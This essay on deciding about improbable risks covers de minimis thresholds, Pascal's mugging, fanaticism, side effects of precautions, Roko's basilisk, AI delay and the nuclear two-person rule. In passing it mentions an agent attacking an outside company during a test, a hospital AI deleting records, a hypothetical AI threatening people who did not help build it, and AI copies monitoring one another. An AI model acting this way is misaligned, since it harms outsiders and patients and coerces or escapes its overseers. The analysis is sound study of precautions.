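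In a later exchange, the risk researchers Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as useful for handling risk in practice (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a way to save time, since a hospital can't investigate every risk and will seldom regret skipping the most improbable ones. But saving time is no reason to refuse a precaution once somebody has done the calculation and found that it costs little enough to be worth taking.

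A threshold makes no difference to the decision about the hospital's copy. The $1,000 copy breaks even at a probability of 1 in 9,000, so it would be too expensive at any probability below Buffon's figure anyway. A threshold matters when the harm is so great that the break-even probability falls below it, and the result then also depends on whose action we are judging. The government programme that Shulman and Thornley describe would pass Buffon's threshold, but one citizen's share of it would not, because that share has only a 3 in a trillion chance of making the difference. If every citizen followed Buffon, none would contribute voluntarily to the programme, even though they would all vote for it.

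Monton's threshold is much lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he allows that other people may reasonably choose different ones. The citizen's contribution would count under his threshold. The gap between Buffon's figure and Monton's shows that the idea of a threshold gives little guidance by itself. But an arbitrary threshold isn't necessarily a bad one, since speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too.

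### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Some philosophers use a criterion other than probability to decide which possibilities we may ignore. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, adds a second, non-probabilistic kind of risk to decision theory, based on how abnormal an event would be. On this approach, we may ignore an event only if it would be abnormal enough. A given ticket in a million-ticket lottery will probably lose, but its winning would not be abnormal, since some ticket has to win. It would be abnormal for a careful witness to describe a fire that never happened, because we would want an explanation.

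This fits the hospital case well. A working curse would be extremely abnormal, while software does sometimes delete the wrong files. It also avoids the splitting problem, because a list of a thousand very abnormal events is no more normal than its least abnormal item. But we learn what is normal from experience, and we have little experience with new AI systems. Until July 2026, most people would have thought it abnormal for an agent taking a test to attack an outside company.

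The essay *Expected Value Fanaticism*, on the website Utilitarianism.net, also discusses discounting possibilities based on what we know. In its simplest form, this means ignoring a possibility if we know it won't happen. The builder would probably welcome this rule, because he thinks he knows that the system won't delete the records. But the colleague's complaint is that the builder doesn't know this, so they would still have the same disagreement.

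### A ceiling on value

Another approach leaves probabilities alone and limits how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose we value the loss of *n* lives with this formula:

Loss = *V* × *n* ÷ (*n* + 10 billion)

Here *V* is $118 quadrillion, the value of 10 billion lives at $11.8 million each. When *n* is small, each life counts for almost the full $11.8 million. The loss reaches half of *V* at 10 billion deaths and 99% of it at a trillion, but it never exceeds *V*.

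With this ceiling, a mugger's threat counts as at most $118 quadrillion of harm, however many victims he names. If our credence in the threat is 10⁻²⁰, avoiding the harm is worth at most about a tenth of a cent, so we keep our five dollars. The ceiling justifies refusing only if our credence is low enough. At one in a quadrillion, avoiding the same harm would be worth up to $118.

A ceiling also solves a mathematical problem. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, explains that an agent facing unlimited stakes may be unable to calculate an expected value. As it considers stranger hypotheses, the number of lives involved can grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so the sum never converges. If no outcome can count for more than *V*, the expected loss can't exceed *V*, because the probabilities add up to 1.

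The drawback is that large differences near the ceiling hardly matter. Under the formula above, we would prefer a 1% chance of any number of deaths to a 1.02% chance of a trillion deaths. A trillion deaths already count for 99% of the maximum, so the slightly lower probability outweighs any additional deaths. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially implausible, since additional years of a bad life don't seem less bad than earlier ones.

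They also give an example with good outcomes, in which two options each depend on a coin toss. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is already close enough to the ceiling, the first option ranks higher because it avoids the extra second of misery, even though the chance of heads is 50%.

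The value of a precaution could also depend on unrelated events. Suppose we learned that a trillion people had died in a disaster in another galaxy. If the formula applies to all deaths in the universe, the death of everyone on Earth would now add less than 0.01% of *V*, compared with 44% before. Preventing it would be worth nearly 6,000 times less, so a government would need to know about deaths in other galaxies before deciding whether to buy a safeguard.

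None of this affects the decision about copying the records. A hospital has too few patients to come near the ceiling, so it would value their lives almost exactly as before. The ceiling matters to someone comparing enormous catastrophes, because it can make a worse one look hardly worse.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving the mugger's story a lower probability. In a world where one person decides the fate of *N* people, only one person in *N* can be that person. So before seeing any evidence, we should think it very unlikely that we are the one who decides, and less likely the larger *N* is. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. He allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an event, and up to ten decisions shaping each person's fate, so he puts the starting probability at no more than 100 ÷ *N*.

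If *q* is the probability that the rest of the mugger's story is true, the expected number of lives at stake is at most:

*N* × (100 ÷ *N*) × *q* = 100*q*

The expected value no longer depends on how many people the mugger claims are at stake, so the mugger gains nothing by raising the number. This argument gives a reason why credence should fall in proportion to the number of people, which simply declaring big claims incredible does not.

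Yudkowsky then tells a story about someone who takes the penalty too far. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰. When the man refuses, the mugger opens a fiery gap in the sky, and people in the street start screaming. The man still refuses. He admits that the mugger has strange powers, but he says he would need something like a googol bits of evidence to believe that so many lives depend on him, more than his senses could ever take in. He thinks it would always be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the experience.

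A few days later a physicist shows him simple equations that exactly fit all the data on dark energy. He rejects those too, because if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and people alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves. He has made himself unable to learn an ordinary scientific fact because it would make his own actions too important.

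The penalty causes less trouble with smaller numbers. Yudkowsky supposes that the universe we can reach might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. The prior probability of being in such a position is around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome this, and our eyes send the brain about a megabit every second, so we can become convinced that we are living on Earth at an early stage of history.

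Yudkowsky isn't satisfied with the result, because someone who accepts the penalty should respond to the strength of the mugger's evidence but not to how many lives he claims to save, which seems an odd state of mind. Yudkowsky still knows of no better starting point than combining a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. The leverage penalty also doesn't obviously help Bostrom's Pascal, whose mugger offers extra days of life to Pascal himself. That offer doesn't put Pascal in charge of a vast population, so Hanson's argument gives no clear reason to doubt it.

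In the hospital case, the penalty is trivial. It may be unusual to be responsible for 10,000 patients' records, but the builder has a contract showing that he is. The probability in the break-even formula already accounts for evidence like this, so we shouldn't apply the penalty to it again. The penalty matters for unsupported claims about enormous numbers of people.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no rule can avoid every unpleasant conclusion. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%.

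| Exchanges accepted | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each exchange looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts them all has given up a certain year for almost nothing and dies that night. There are three ways to respond:

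- Recklessness: accept the last ticket. However good a certain outcome is, and however small a probability is, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- Timidity: refuse one of the exchanges. At some point even a tiny fall in probability matters more than any increase in the prize.
- Giving up transitivity: agree that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. Normally, if A is better than B and B is better than C, we conclude that A is better than C.

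Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that a small enough chance of a large enough good can outweigh any guaranteed good. Maximizing expected value leads to recklessness whenever the value of outcomes has no limit. Capping that value or using tail discounting leads to timidity.

We can build the same chain with harms, which are more relevant to precautions. It seems better for one person to die for certain than for ten people to die with a probability of 99.9%, and better for ten to die with that probability than for 100 to die with a probability of about 99.8%. After 50,000 such steps, each multiplying the number of deaths by ten and the probability by 0.999, we would have to let one person die to avoid a risk of less than 1 in 10²¹ that 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ people die. Anyone who refuses has to say which step was wrong or give up transitivity.

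### What each answer costs

Beckstead and Thomas argue against the timid answer without starting from a certain payoff. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can replace the prize with one that usually saves 10,000 but has a 1% chance of malfunctioning, in which case it saves 999. This is clearly an improvement, because at worst it saves one life fewer. We repeat the change, each time multiplying the usual number by ten and subtracting one from the number saved in a malfunction. After 1,000 changes, a malfunction saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. A timid rule that ranks this no higher than the original raffle has to reject at least one of these improvements.

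Recklessness has problems beyond being unattractive. In a St Petersburg game whose prizes are units of value instead of dollars, a reckless player thinks the game is better than any prize it can give. Whatever she wins, she would rather hand it back and play again, although the new game is no better than the one she just finished. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless views, not only expected value, lead to preferences like this unless they violate an even more plausible principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens.

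Recklessness also leads to Pascal's original wager. If a tiny chance of a huge finite prize beats a certain good, the same chance of an infinite prize must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who could build an excellent finite society and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. As long as they aren't completely certain, they would spend nearly everything on research into achieving it, even as they became more certain that it was hopeless.

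A well-known problem with giving up transitivity is that it can lead someone to lose money repeatedly. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers the first ticket to the last, could pay the devil a dollar to swap the last ticket for the first. The devil could then offer the same exchanges again and collect another dollar at the end. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think it is fair to take it more seriously given the difficulties with the other answers.

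They also argue that it may be hard to stay timid for anyone who isn't sure which theory of value is right. Suppose we combine two theories by adding their weighted values, as expected utility theory would under some plausible assumptions. If one theory has a ceiling on value and gets nearly all the weight, while the other has no ceiling and gets a weight of one in a thousand, the combined value still has no ceiling, because a thousandth of an unlimited quantity is unlimited. We would then be reckless even though we think recklessness is probably wrong. Someone could avoid this by following only the theory they find most credible, or take the result as evidence against combining moral theories in this way.

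### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022) accepts the reckless conclusion in *In defense of fanaticism*. Harris's *Summary* of the paper illustrates it with a donor who has £1,500. She can either pay for mosquito nets, which will very probably save a life, or fund research into simulating brains, which might allow valuable life to continue indefinitely but is probably physically impossible. A fanatic will fund the research if the possible benefit is large enough.

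Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that people who reject it must accept something worse. They must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide. Their choices must depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. And they must often refuse to rank two gambles the way they know they would if they learned more. For example, someone might know that she would choose the research whatever she found out about ancient Egypt, yet decline to choose it before finding out.

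This makes a strong case that every alternative to fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but it doesn't show that fanaticism has the least serious ones. A fanatic also has to accept the choices of the St Petersburg player who keeps trading in her winnings and the descendants who never stop looking for infinity. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024) continued the debate in *Ethics*, which also published Wilkinson's paper.

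Defenders of fanaticism can say that our intuitions about such numbers are unreliable. Nobody can picture 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and when we imagine the mugger or the devil, we probably keep suspecting a trick even if the story rules one out. Beckstead and Thomas take this suspicion seriously. It may explain why paying the mugger seems absurd, but it also supports refusing in practice, because real offers of this kind tend to be tricks.

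An AI system that took fanaticism literally would be as easy to manipulate as the hospital system that gave in to an absurd threat. For this reason, *Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint by Razdan, proposes combining a probability cut-off with limits on utility. That may be good engineering even if fanaticism is true, just as a bank can sensibly forbid its cashiers to accept offers that a wise investor would consider.

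A much weaker rule, listed in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, requires only that we respect stochastic dominance. It recommends neither taking the gamble nor refusing it. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. A free precaution that only reduces the chance of harm dominates doing nothing, so the rule requires us to take it. But if the precaution costs a dollar, doing nothing has a better chance of the very best result, in which there is no disaster and we keep the dollar. Without further assumptions, the rule would permit the hospital either to buy the copy or not, so it wouldn't help the hospital decide.

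### One precaution under each rule

Suppose a $1 million safeguard would halve the chance of an AI disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. The loss is about $94 quadrillion, as with the curse that kills everyone, so the safeguard breaks even if the chance of disaster without it is about 1 in 47 billion. The table shows whether we should buy it under each rule. The last column adds somebody's claim that the disaster would also prevent 10⁴⁰ future lives, and we value each of those lives as much as a present one.

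| Rule | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰, with 10⁴⁰ lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no ceiling (fanaticism) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Threshold of 1 in 10 million, or tail discounting at that level | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ceiling of $118 quadrillion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leverage penalty | Yes | Yes | No | No, without strong evidence |

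In the row for the leverage penalty, the probabilities in the first three columns are assumed to take account of the evidence already. In the last column, 10⁻²⁰ is the probability of the story before the penalty. The penalty multiplies it by 100 ÷ 10⁴⁰, leaving 10⁻⁵⁸, which is far too low to justify the safeguard unless enough evidence makes up the difference. The table omits the rules based on abnormality and knowledge because their answers would depend on how the disaster was supposed to happen.

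At a probability of 1 in 100, every rule in the table favors buying the safeguard. At 1 in a million, only a threshold as high as Buffon's rules it out, which means giving up about $47 billion of expected benefit to save $1 million. At 10⁻²⁰, even a fanatic wouldn't buy it to protect the people alive today, because it would be worth about a twentieth of a cent. Fanaticism gives a different answer from the other rules only when the stake grows to 10⁴⁰ lives.

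The hospital doesn't have to choose between these rules. At 1 in 100, all of them recommend buying the $1,000 copy. At 1 in a million, the copy would prevent only $9 of expected harm, so it isn't worth buying even under plain expected value.

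## What precautions cost and the harms they can cause

The hospital's copy costs $1,000 in storage and staff time, and it could also do harm. Thieves might steal patients' files from it, so the hospital would have to guard its records in two places. A harm that a precaution causes or makes more likely is called a countervailing risk. Theft is an ordinary, well-documented danger, unlike the imagined AI that punishes hospitals for keeping copies, so the colleague can't dismiss the risk of theft as made up to win an argument.

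Suppose a precaution raises the probability of some other harm, *K*, by an amount *r*. The expected cost of this side effect is *r* × *K*, and the precaution is worth taking when:

*p* × *f* × *H* > *C* + *r* × *K*

Dividing both sides by *f* × *H* gives the new break-even rule:

Break-even probability = (*C* + *r* × *K*) ÷ (*f* × *H*)

As before, the copy removes nine-tenths of the risk of a $10 million loss. Suppose the chance of that loss is 1 in 5,000, a theft of patients' files would cost $5 million, and keeping the copy raises the chance of a theft by 1 in 2,500.

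| | No copy | Copy, ignoring theft | Copy, including theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from deletion | $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Cost of the copy | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss from theft | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,200 | $3,200 |

The copy saves the hospital $800 in expectation if it ignores theft, but costs it $1,200 if it includes the added 1 in 2,500 risk of theft. Including theft raises the break-even probability from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 3,000, and the hospital's estimate of 1 in 5,000 lies between the two.

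The hospital may also be able to reduce this side effect. If encrypting the copy costs $100 and cuts the added risk of theft to 1 in 25,000, the total falls to $1,500, and the copy is once again worth buying. Somebody could lose the encryption key, but that risk is probably even smaller.

### The cockpit door

One aviation precaution had a deadly side effect. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors that lock from the inside. Crew outside could enter an emergency code, but a pilot inside could block it in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal it.

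On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked the door. The captain tried to break it down but couldn't. The co-pilot flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The doors may still have been a good precaution. Ignoring what they cost to install, they have saved lives on balance, in expectation, if there is more than a 5% chance that they have prevented one attack as deadly as those of 2001. That seems quite likely, although we can count the deaths on flight 9525 but not the hijackings that the doors prevented.

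Within days, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, so a member of the cabin crew would go in whenever a pilot left. Critics pointed out that the door would open more often, and that the extra person near the controls had usually gone through less vetting than a pilot. The benefit was also uncertain, since a flight attendant could open the door for the captain but might not be able to stop a determined pilot. In 2016 the agency relaxed its recommendation and let airlines decide after assessing the risks.

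A hospital could repeat the mistake by giving one administrator the only key to the copy. That would protect the records from the AI system but not from the administrator.

### Sunstein's objection

Airlines couldn't comply with a rule that forbade anything carrying a risk of disaster, because a locked cockpit door might shut out the captain and an unlocked one might let in a hijacker. Cass Sunstein argues that strong precautionary principles forbid both action and inaction, so anyone who applied one consistently would be paralysed.

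Medicines are one of his examples. A regulator that holds back a new drug until its safety is beyond doubt will protect some patients from side effects, but others will die of diseases the drug would have treated. A principle that forbids risking patients' lives rules out both approving the drug and holding it back.

Sunstein also explains why people who believe in such principles don't feel paralysed. They notice only some of the risks, often those that a recent event has made easy to imagine. In 2001 people were thinking about hijackers, and in 2015 about suicidal pilots. Each time, it seemed clear what the principle required because people weren't thinking about the other danger.

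The break-even rule avoids paralysis by comparing the two sides, but it works only if people look for harms on both. If the colleague lists everything the AI system might do to the records but never asks what might happen to the copy, he is making the mistake Sunstein describes, even if he uses the right formula. Sunstein accepts precautions but wants governments to weigh their costs and side effects, and to reserve extra caution for possible catastrophes.

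### Roko's basilisk

Some precautions seem to have no costs or side effects. A well-known example began on LessWrong in July 2010, when a user called Roko described a threat from an AI that didn't exist yet. The threat became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing about it supposedly put you in danger.

The idea came from the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about cooperation. In an example on LessWrong's wiki, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get $1 each when they could have had $10.

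An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an act only by its effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, it defects even against an exact copy of itself, although the copy will make the same choice. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that its choice and the copy's will match. Two agents who each know that the other follows this theory can cooperate without communicating, even if one lives long after the other.

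Roko noticed that threats might work across time in the same way. If you could predict exactly how a future AI would reason, and saw that it would punish anyone who had known about it and hadn't helped, you would have a reason to help before it existed. The AI in turn would seem to have a reason to carry out the threat, because people who could predict this would help.

Roko imagined a benevolent AI, built to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which is fairly hostile to LessWrong, explains that more than 150,000 people die every day and that such an AI might save many of them if it came sooner. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who knew about the risk of human extinction but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing it. It would be especially likely to punish those who had considered that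 it might do this, because they could best predict what it would do.

The LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko saw the danger as a reason not to build an AI of this kind, although many retellings treat his argument as an attempt to raise money. He also offered worried donors a cheap precaution, which was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of the draw happens in some branch of the universe, so some version of the donor would win and pay.

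### Why most readers rejected it

Most people who replied on LessWrong thought no sensible AI would carry out the threat, since punishing people afterwards would use up resources without changing the past. An AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to punish them.

Timeless decision theory makes this objection less decisive, but Yudkowsky pointed out another obstacle. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and helped, so that it never had to carry the threat out. The threat should therefore persuade only someone who understood the AI's reasoning well enough to rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried. He also argued that people should ignore such threats, because an AI that can predict you will ignore it gains nothing by threatening you.

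These replies assume that the AI is sane, and the hospital colleague would normally object that it might not be. That objection doesn't support the basilisk argument, because an insane AI could just as easily punish those who helped build it. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko compared the idea to Pascal's wager in 2020 and accepted that the many-gods objection applies to both.

The estimate of 1 in 500 that came up in the discussion of Orphan's Basilisk came from Roko. In a comment some time after the original post, quoted in *Roko's Basilisk* (Felton, 2025), he wrote that he wished he had never come across ideas that could do him so much harm, even with only a small probability, "more like 1/500 type numbers". He didn't explain how he arrived at this estimate.

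That probability looks much too high. RationalWiki lists about a dozen conditions that must hold for the threat to work. For example, a person must be able to predict a superintelligence, the AI must be able to reconstruct that person from surviving records, and the person must care what happens to the reconstruction. If nine of these conditions each had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the probability of all nine holding would be 1 in 512. Several of them seem to have far less than an even chance.

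### The deletion of the post

Yudkowsky replied to Roko angrily and called him an idiot. Within hours he deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic from the site. He wrote in his notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

Many people concluded that Eliezer Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk. He later wrote on Reddit that it had never occurred to him that Roko's scenario might be right. He had deleted the post because he was afraid that "some unknown variant" of the idea might be dangerous. He thought nobody gained anything from reading about it, so its probability of being true "was irrelevant".

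This is the small-risk argument applied to a precaution that supposedly has no side effects, so any chance of harm is enough to justify it. Yudkowsky's reasoning was valid, but he was wrong about the side effects. The ban made people curious, and other websites began to explain the idea that people couldn't discuss on LessWrong. By 2014 the basilisk had appeared in the magazine *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd*.

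Suppose 1,000 people would have read the post if he had left it alone, and a million heard about the idea because of the ban. Then the ban multiplied the expected number of people harmed by a thousand, whatever the chance that hearing the idea harms someone. The ban was therefore the wrong choice at any probability above zero, so the exact probability still didn't matter to the decision.

RationalWiki reports that the ban also led one user to threaten to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely every time a post was censored, by emailing bloggers who might help bring about a harmful regulation. Yudkowsky didn't give in. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, and he has since called removing the post "a huge mistake".

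Yudkowsky couldn't easily have predicted how far the story would spread. A reader of *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* noted that we hear about censorship mainly when it fails. A bot on one Reddit forum deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Quietly removing Roko's post might have worked, or at least done less harm than publicly shouting at him. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argues that if Yudkowsky thought somebody could turn the idea into a real danger, he shouldn't have drawn attention to it. If he didn't think so, it argues, the long ban was a poor way to teach people to handle dangerous information.

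Some readers were distressed. Roko mentioned a person at the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation co-founded by Yudkowsky, who had had terrible nightmares about this kind of punishment. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers, 8.8% of the 1,606 people who answered the question said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk. A further 11.8% said they had, but only because they worry about everything. These figures don't show how many people suffered badly, because respondents chose to take part and the question covered a moment's unease as well as serious distress. RationalWiki's editors also received emails from readers who couldn't stop worrying even though they knew the idea was silly, a kind of anxiety that therapists are used to helping people with.

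This distress was a better reason to remove the post than the threat was, because it didn't depend on any future AI and its probability wasn't tiny. But the deleted comments included many refutations of Roko's argument, so anxious readers lost some of the material most likely to reassure them.

### Safety measures that invite more danger

A precaution can also do harm by encouraging people to take bigger risks. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that work on AI safety could make an eventual disaster worse for this reason. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. They conclude that it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

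They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

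It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they challenge the reader to find the false premise.

An optimist would reject the first premise, arguing that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people or equipment, such as a regulator or an off switch. They also think near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while a powerful system can do great damage without precision. They think using AI to improve safety wouldn't be enough, because even if its power to protect continued to match its power to harm, a temporary lapse in protection could be disastrous.

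Another response is to accept that a failure will happen and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. One objection is that this work faces the same obstacles, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. Limiting the damage could also postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. Some measures could still help overall. For example, handles on the rock face that let the climber slow her fall might make her safer, even though she climbs higher with them.

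The most serious problem with the argument is that it covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but we should obviously still save the village. Similarly, if an early AI accident didn't stop people from building more powerful systems, leaving out the safety measures would add a small disaster before the large one.

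They answer that the case of AI is less clear. We can't be sure that the large disaster is inevitable, and a small one might frighten people into preventing it. Safety measures could also attract investment by making AI look safe, and so bring the large disaster closer. They admit that the overall effect is complicated. This seems to concede a lot. The climber's first fall ends her climb, but AI development might continue after an early accident, so the argument depends on how people would react to one, which the four premises don't cover.

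Still, they have a good point that holds even if failure isn't certain. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that would kill 10,000 people, which makes 10 expected deaths. A safety measure cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000. Because the system now seems so safe, its owners put it in charge of much more, and a failure would kill a million people. The expected deaths rise to 100. The measure would reduce expected deaths only if it made failure more than 100 times less likely.

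Each precaution has to be checked separately for this reaction. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilised surgical instruments, aircraft maintenance checklists, locked front doors and names on hospital medicines, because these don't obviously make anything more dangerous later. A copy of the hospital's records seems to belong on this list, since it doesn't make the AI system more powerful. But if the managers decided that having a copy made it safe to let the system choose drug doses as well, the copy would have made the hospital more dangerous.

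### The cost of waiting

Developers could avoid many of these dangers by delaying powerful AI, but delay may be the most harmful precaution. About 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year. If powerful AI would prevent one death in ten, perhaps by speeding up medical research, each year of delay would mean about 5.5 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, and count every life equally, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of human extinction by at least about 0.07 percentage points, or 1 in 1,500.

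Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000 can't justify the delay on this basis, because removing that risk completely would save 80,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the 5.5 million lost. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could justify the delay if a year of safety research would remove even a hundredth of the risk. This assumes that AI would save that many lives, which nobody knows.

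The best argument for accepting a delay is that it would only postpone the benefits of AI, while extinction would end them permanently. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, on a utilitarian view that counts all future people, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, lowering the risk by one chance in a billion would justify a one-year delay.

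This answer doesn't help the people who would die during the delay, and it works only for someone who gives great weight to people who don't exist yet. It also reintroduces the enormous stakes of Pascal's mugging, so a reduction in risk too small to measure could justify nearly any delay.

The answer is also weaker if AI systems that replaced us would have valuable lives of their own. Human extinction would still be terrible for everyone alive at the time, but it wouldn't remove all value from the future the way an asteroid that destroyed all complex life might. Bostrom's calculation would then need a further argument that a future with only AI would be much worse than one with people.

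Delay could also make the first powerful AI systems more dangerous. If only the more careful developers waited, less careful ones could overtake them and build those systems instead.

### Precautions that people can undo

A precaution is easier to justify if people can drop it when they learn they don't need it. Suppose a company fears a disaster that would cost $10 billion. It thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, and a 9 in 10 chance that it is 1 in a million. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the risk. After a year of research, the company will know which figure is right.

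If the company has to commit to the safeguard for 20 years, it will pay $20 million to prevent about $10 million of expected harm. But if it can stop after the first year, it should try the safeguard. It will lose about $500,000 in expectation that year, with a 1 in 10 chance of finding that the risk is high. In that case, it will keep the safeguard for another 19 years and gain $4 million a year. That chance is worth $7.6 million, so the trial has an expected gain of about $7 million.

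The advantage depends on people learning something and being willing to act on it. Europe's aviation agency relaxed the two-person rule after about a year, but LessWrong kept its ban for five years. Officials may also hesitate to remove a precaution because people would blame them if the disaster then happened, even if removing it had been sensible.

Cancelling a precaution doesn't always undo its effects. Yudkowsky could lift his ban, but he couldn't make people forget the basilisk. People who publicly warn about sign flips could similarly lose credibility that they wouldn't regain by withdrawing the warning. Ending a delay also can't bring back people who died waiting for a treatment.

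A rough estimate of the risk is usually enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort and has few lasting effects, such as keeping an encrypted copy or spending an hour checking code. A mistake does little harm, and people can correct it. Abandoning an AI system that helps to treat patients is a much bigger step, because the hospital may lose staff who know how to use the system and patients may suffer in the meantime. To justify that, the colleague would need good evidence that the danger is substantial and would have to show that a smaller precaution wouldn't remove most of it.

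## How institutions act on dangers they cannot rule out

In the 1950s the US Air Force had to consider a danger like the one that worries the colleague: one of its own people might go mad and set off a nuclear weapon. He would gain nothing by it, and the threat of punishment might not stop him. Deterrence "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman", according to a recollection in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, apparently by the strategist Fred Iklé. The recollection also says that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon.

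### Guarding nuclear weapons against their guards

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), Iklé, the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky studied the problem for the research organisation RAND. No unauthorised explosion had prompted the study, but the Air Force was keeping more bombers loaded and ready, and its newer weapons had their nuclear material sealed inside. Crews had kept that material separate from earlier bombs, which made it much harder for one person to suddenly detonate one.

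Part of the risk could be estimated. According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), the Air Force removed a few hundred people a year from duty because of psychotic disorders. Perhaps ten or twenty of those who worked with nuclear weapons could be expected to have a severe breakdown each year. Nobody had figures for how many of them would try to set off a weapon or how many would succeed, so people could say little more than that it was possible.

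Iklé proposed locks on the weapons and more use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from exploding until they detect conditions that occur only in real use, such as the acceleration of a launch. The US military eventually adopted coded locks. It also adopted a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon and each person present must be able to recognise a wrong move by the other. It also adopted a screening programme that removes people from nuclear duty if their health or conduct raises doubts.

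The two-person rule is useful even when no one can estimate the risk that a guard will go mad. Suppose 1 guard in 10,000 would try to set off a weapon if he had the chance. If guards go mad independently, the chance that both members of a pair would try is 1 in 100 million. The rule reduces the risk by a large factor even if the first figure is ten times too low. It protects less well against a cause that affects both people, such as a forged order, or against one person who can bully the other. Shared causes would be a more serious problem for a company that used one copy of an AI system to watch another, because the two copies have the same training.

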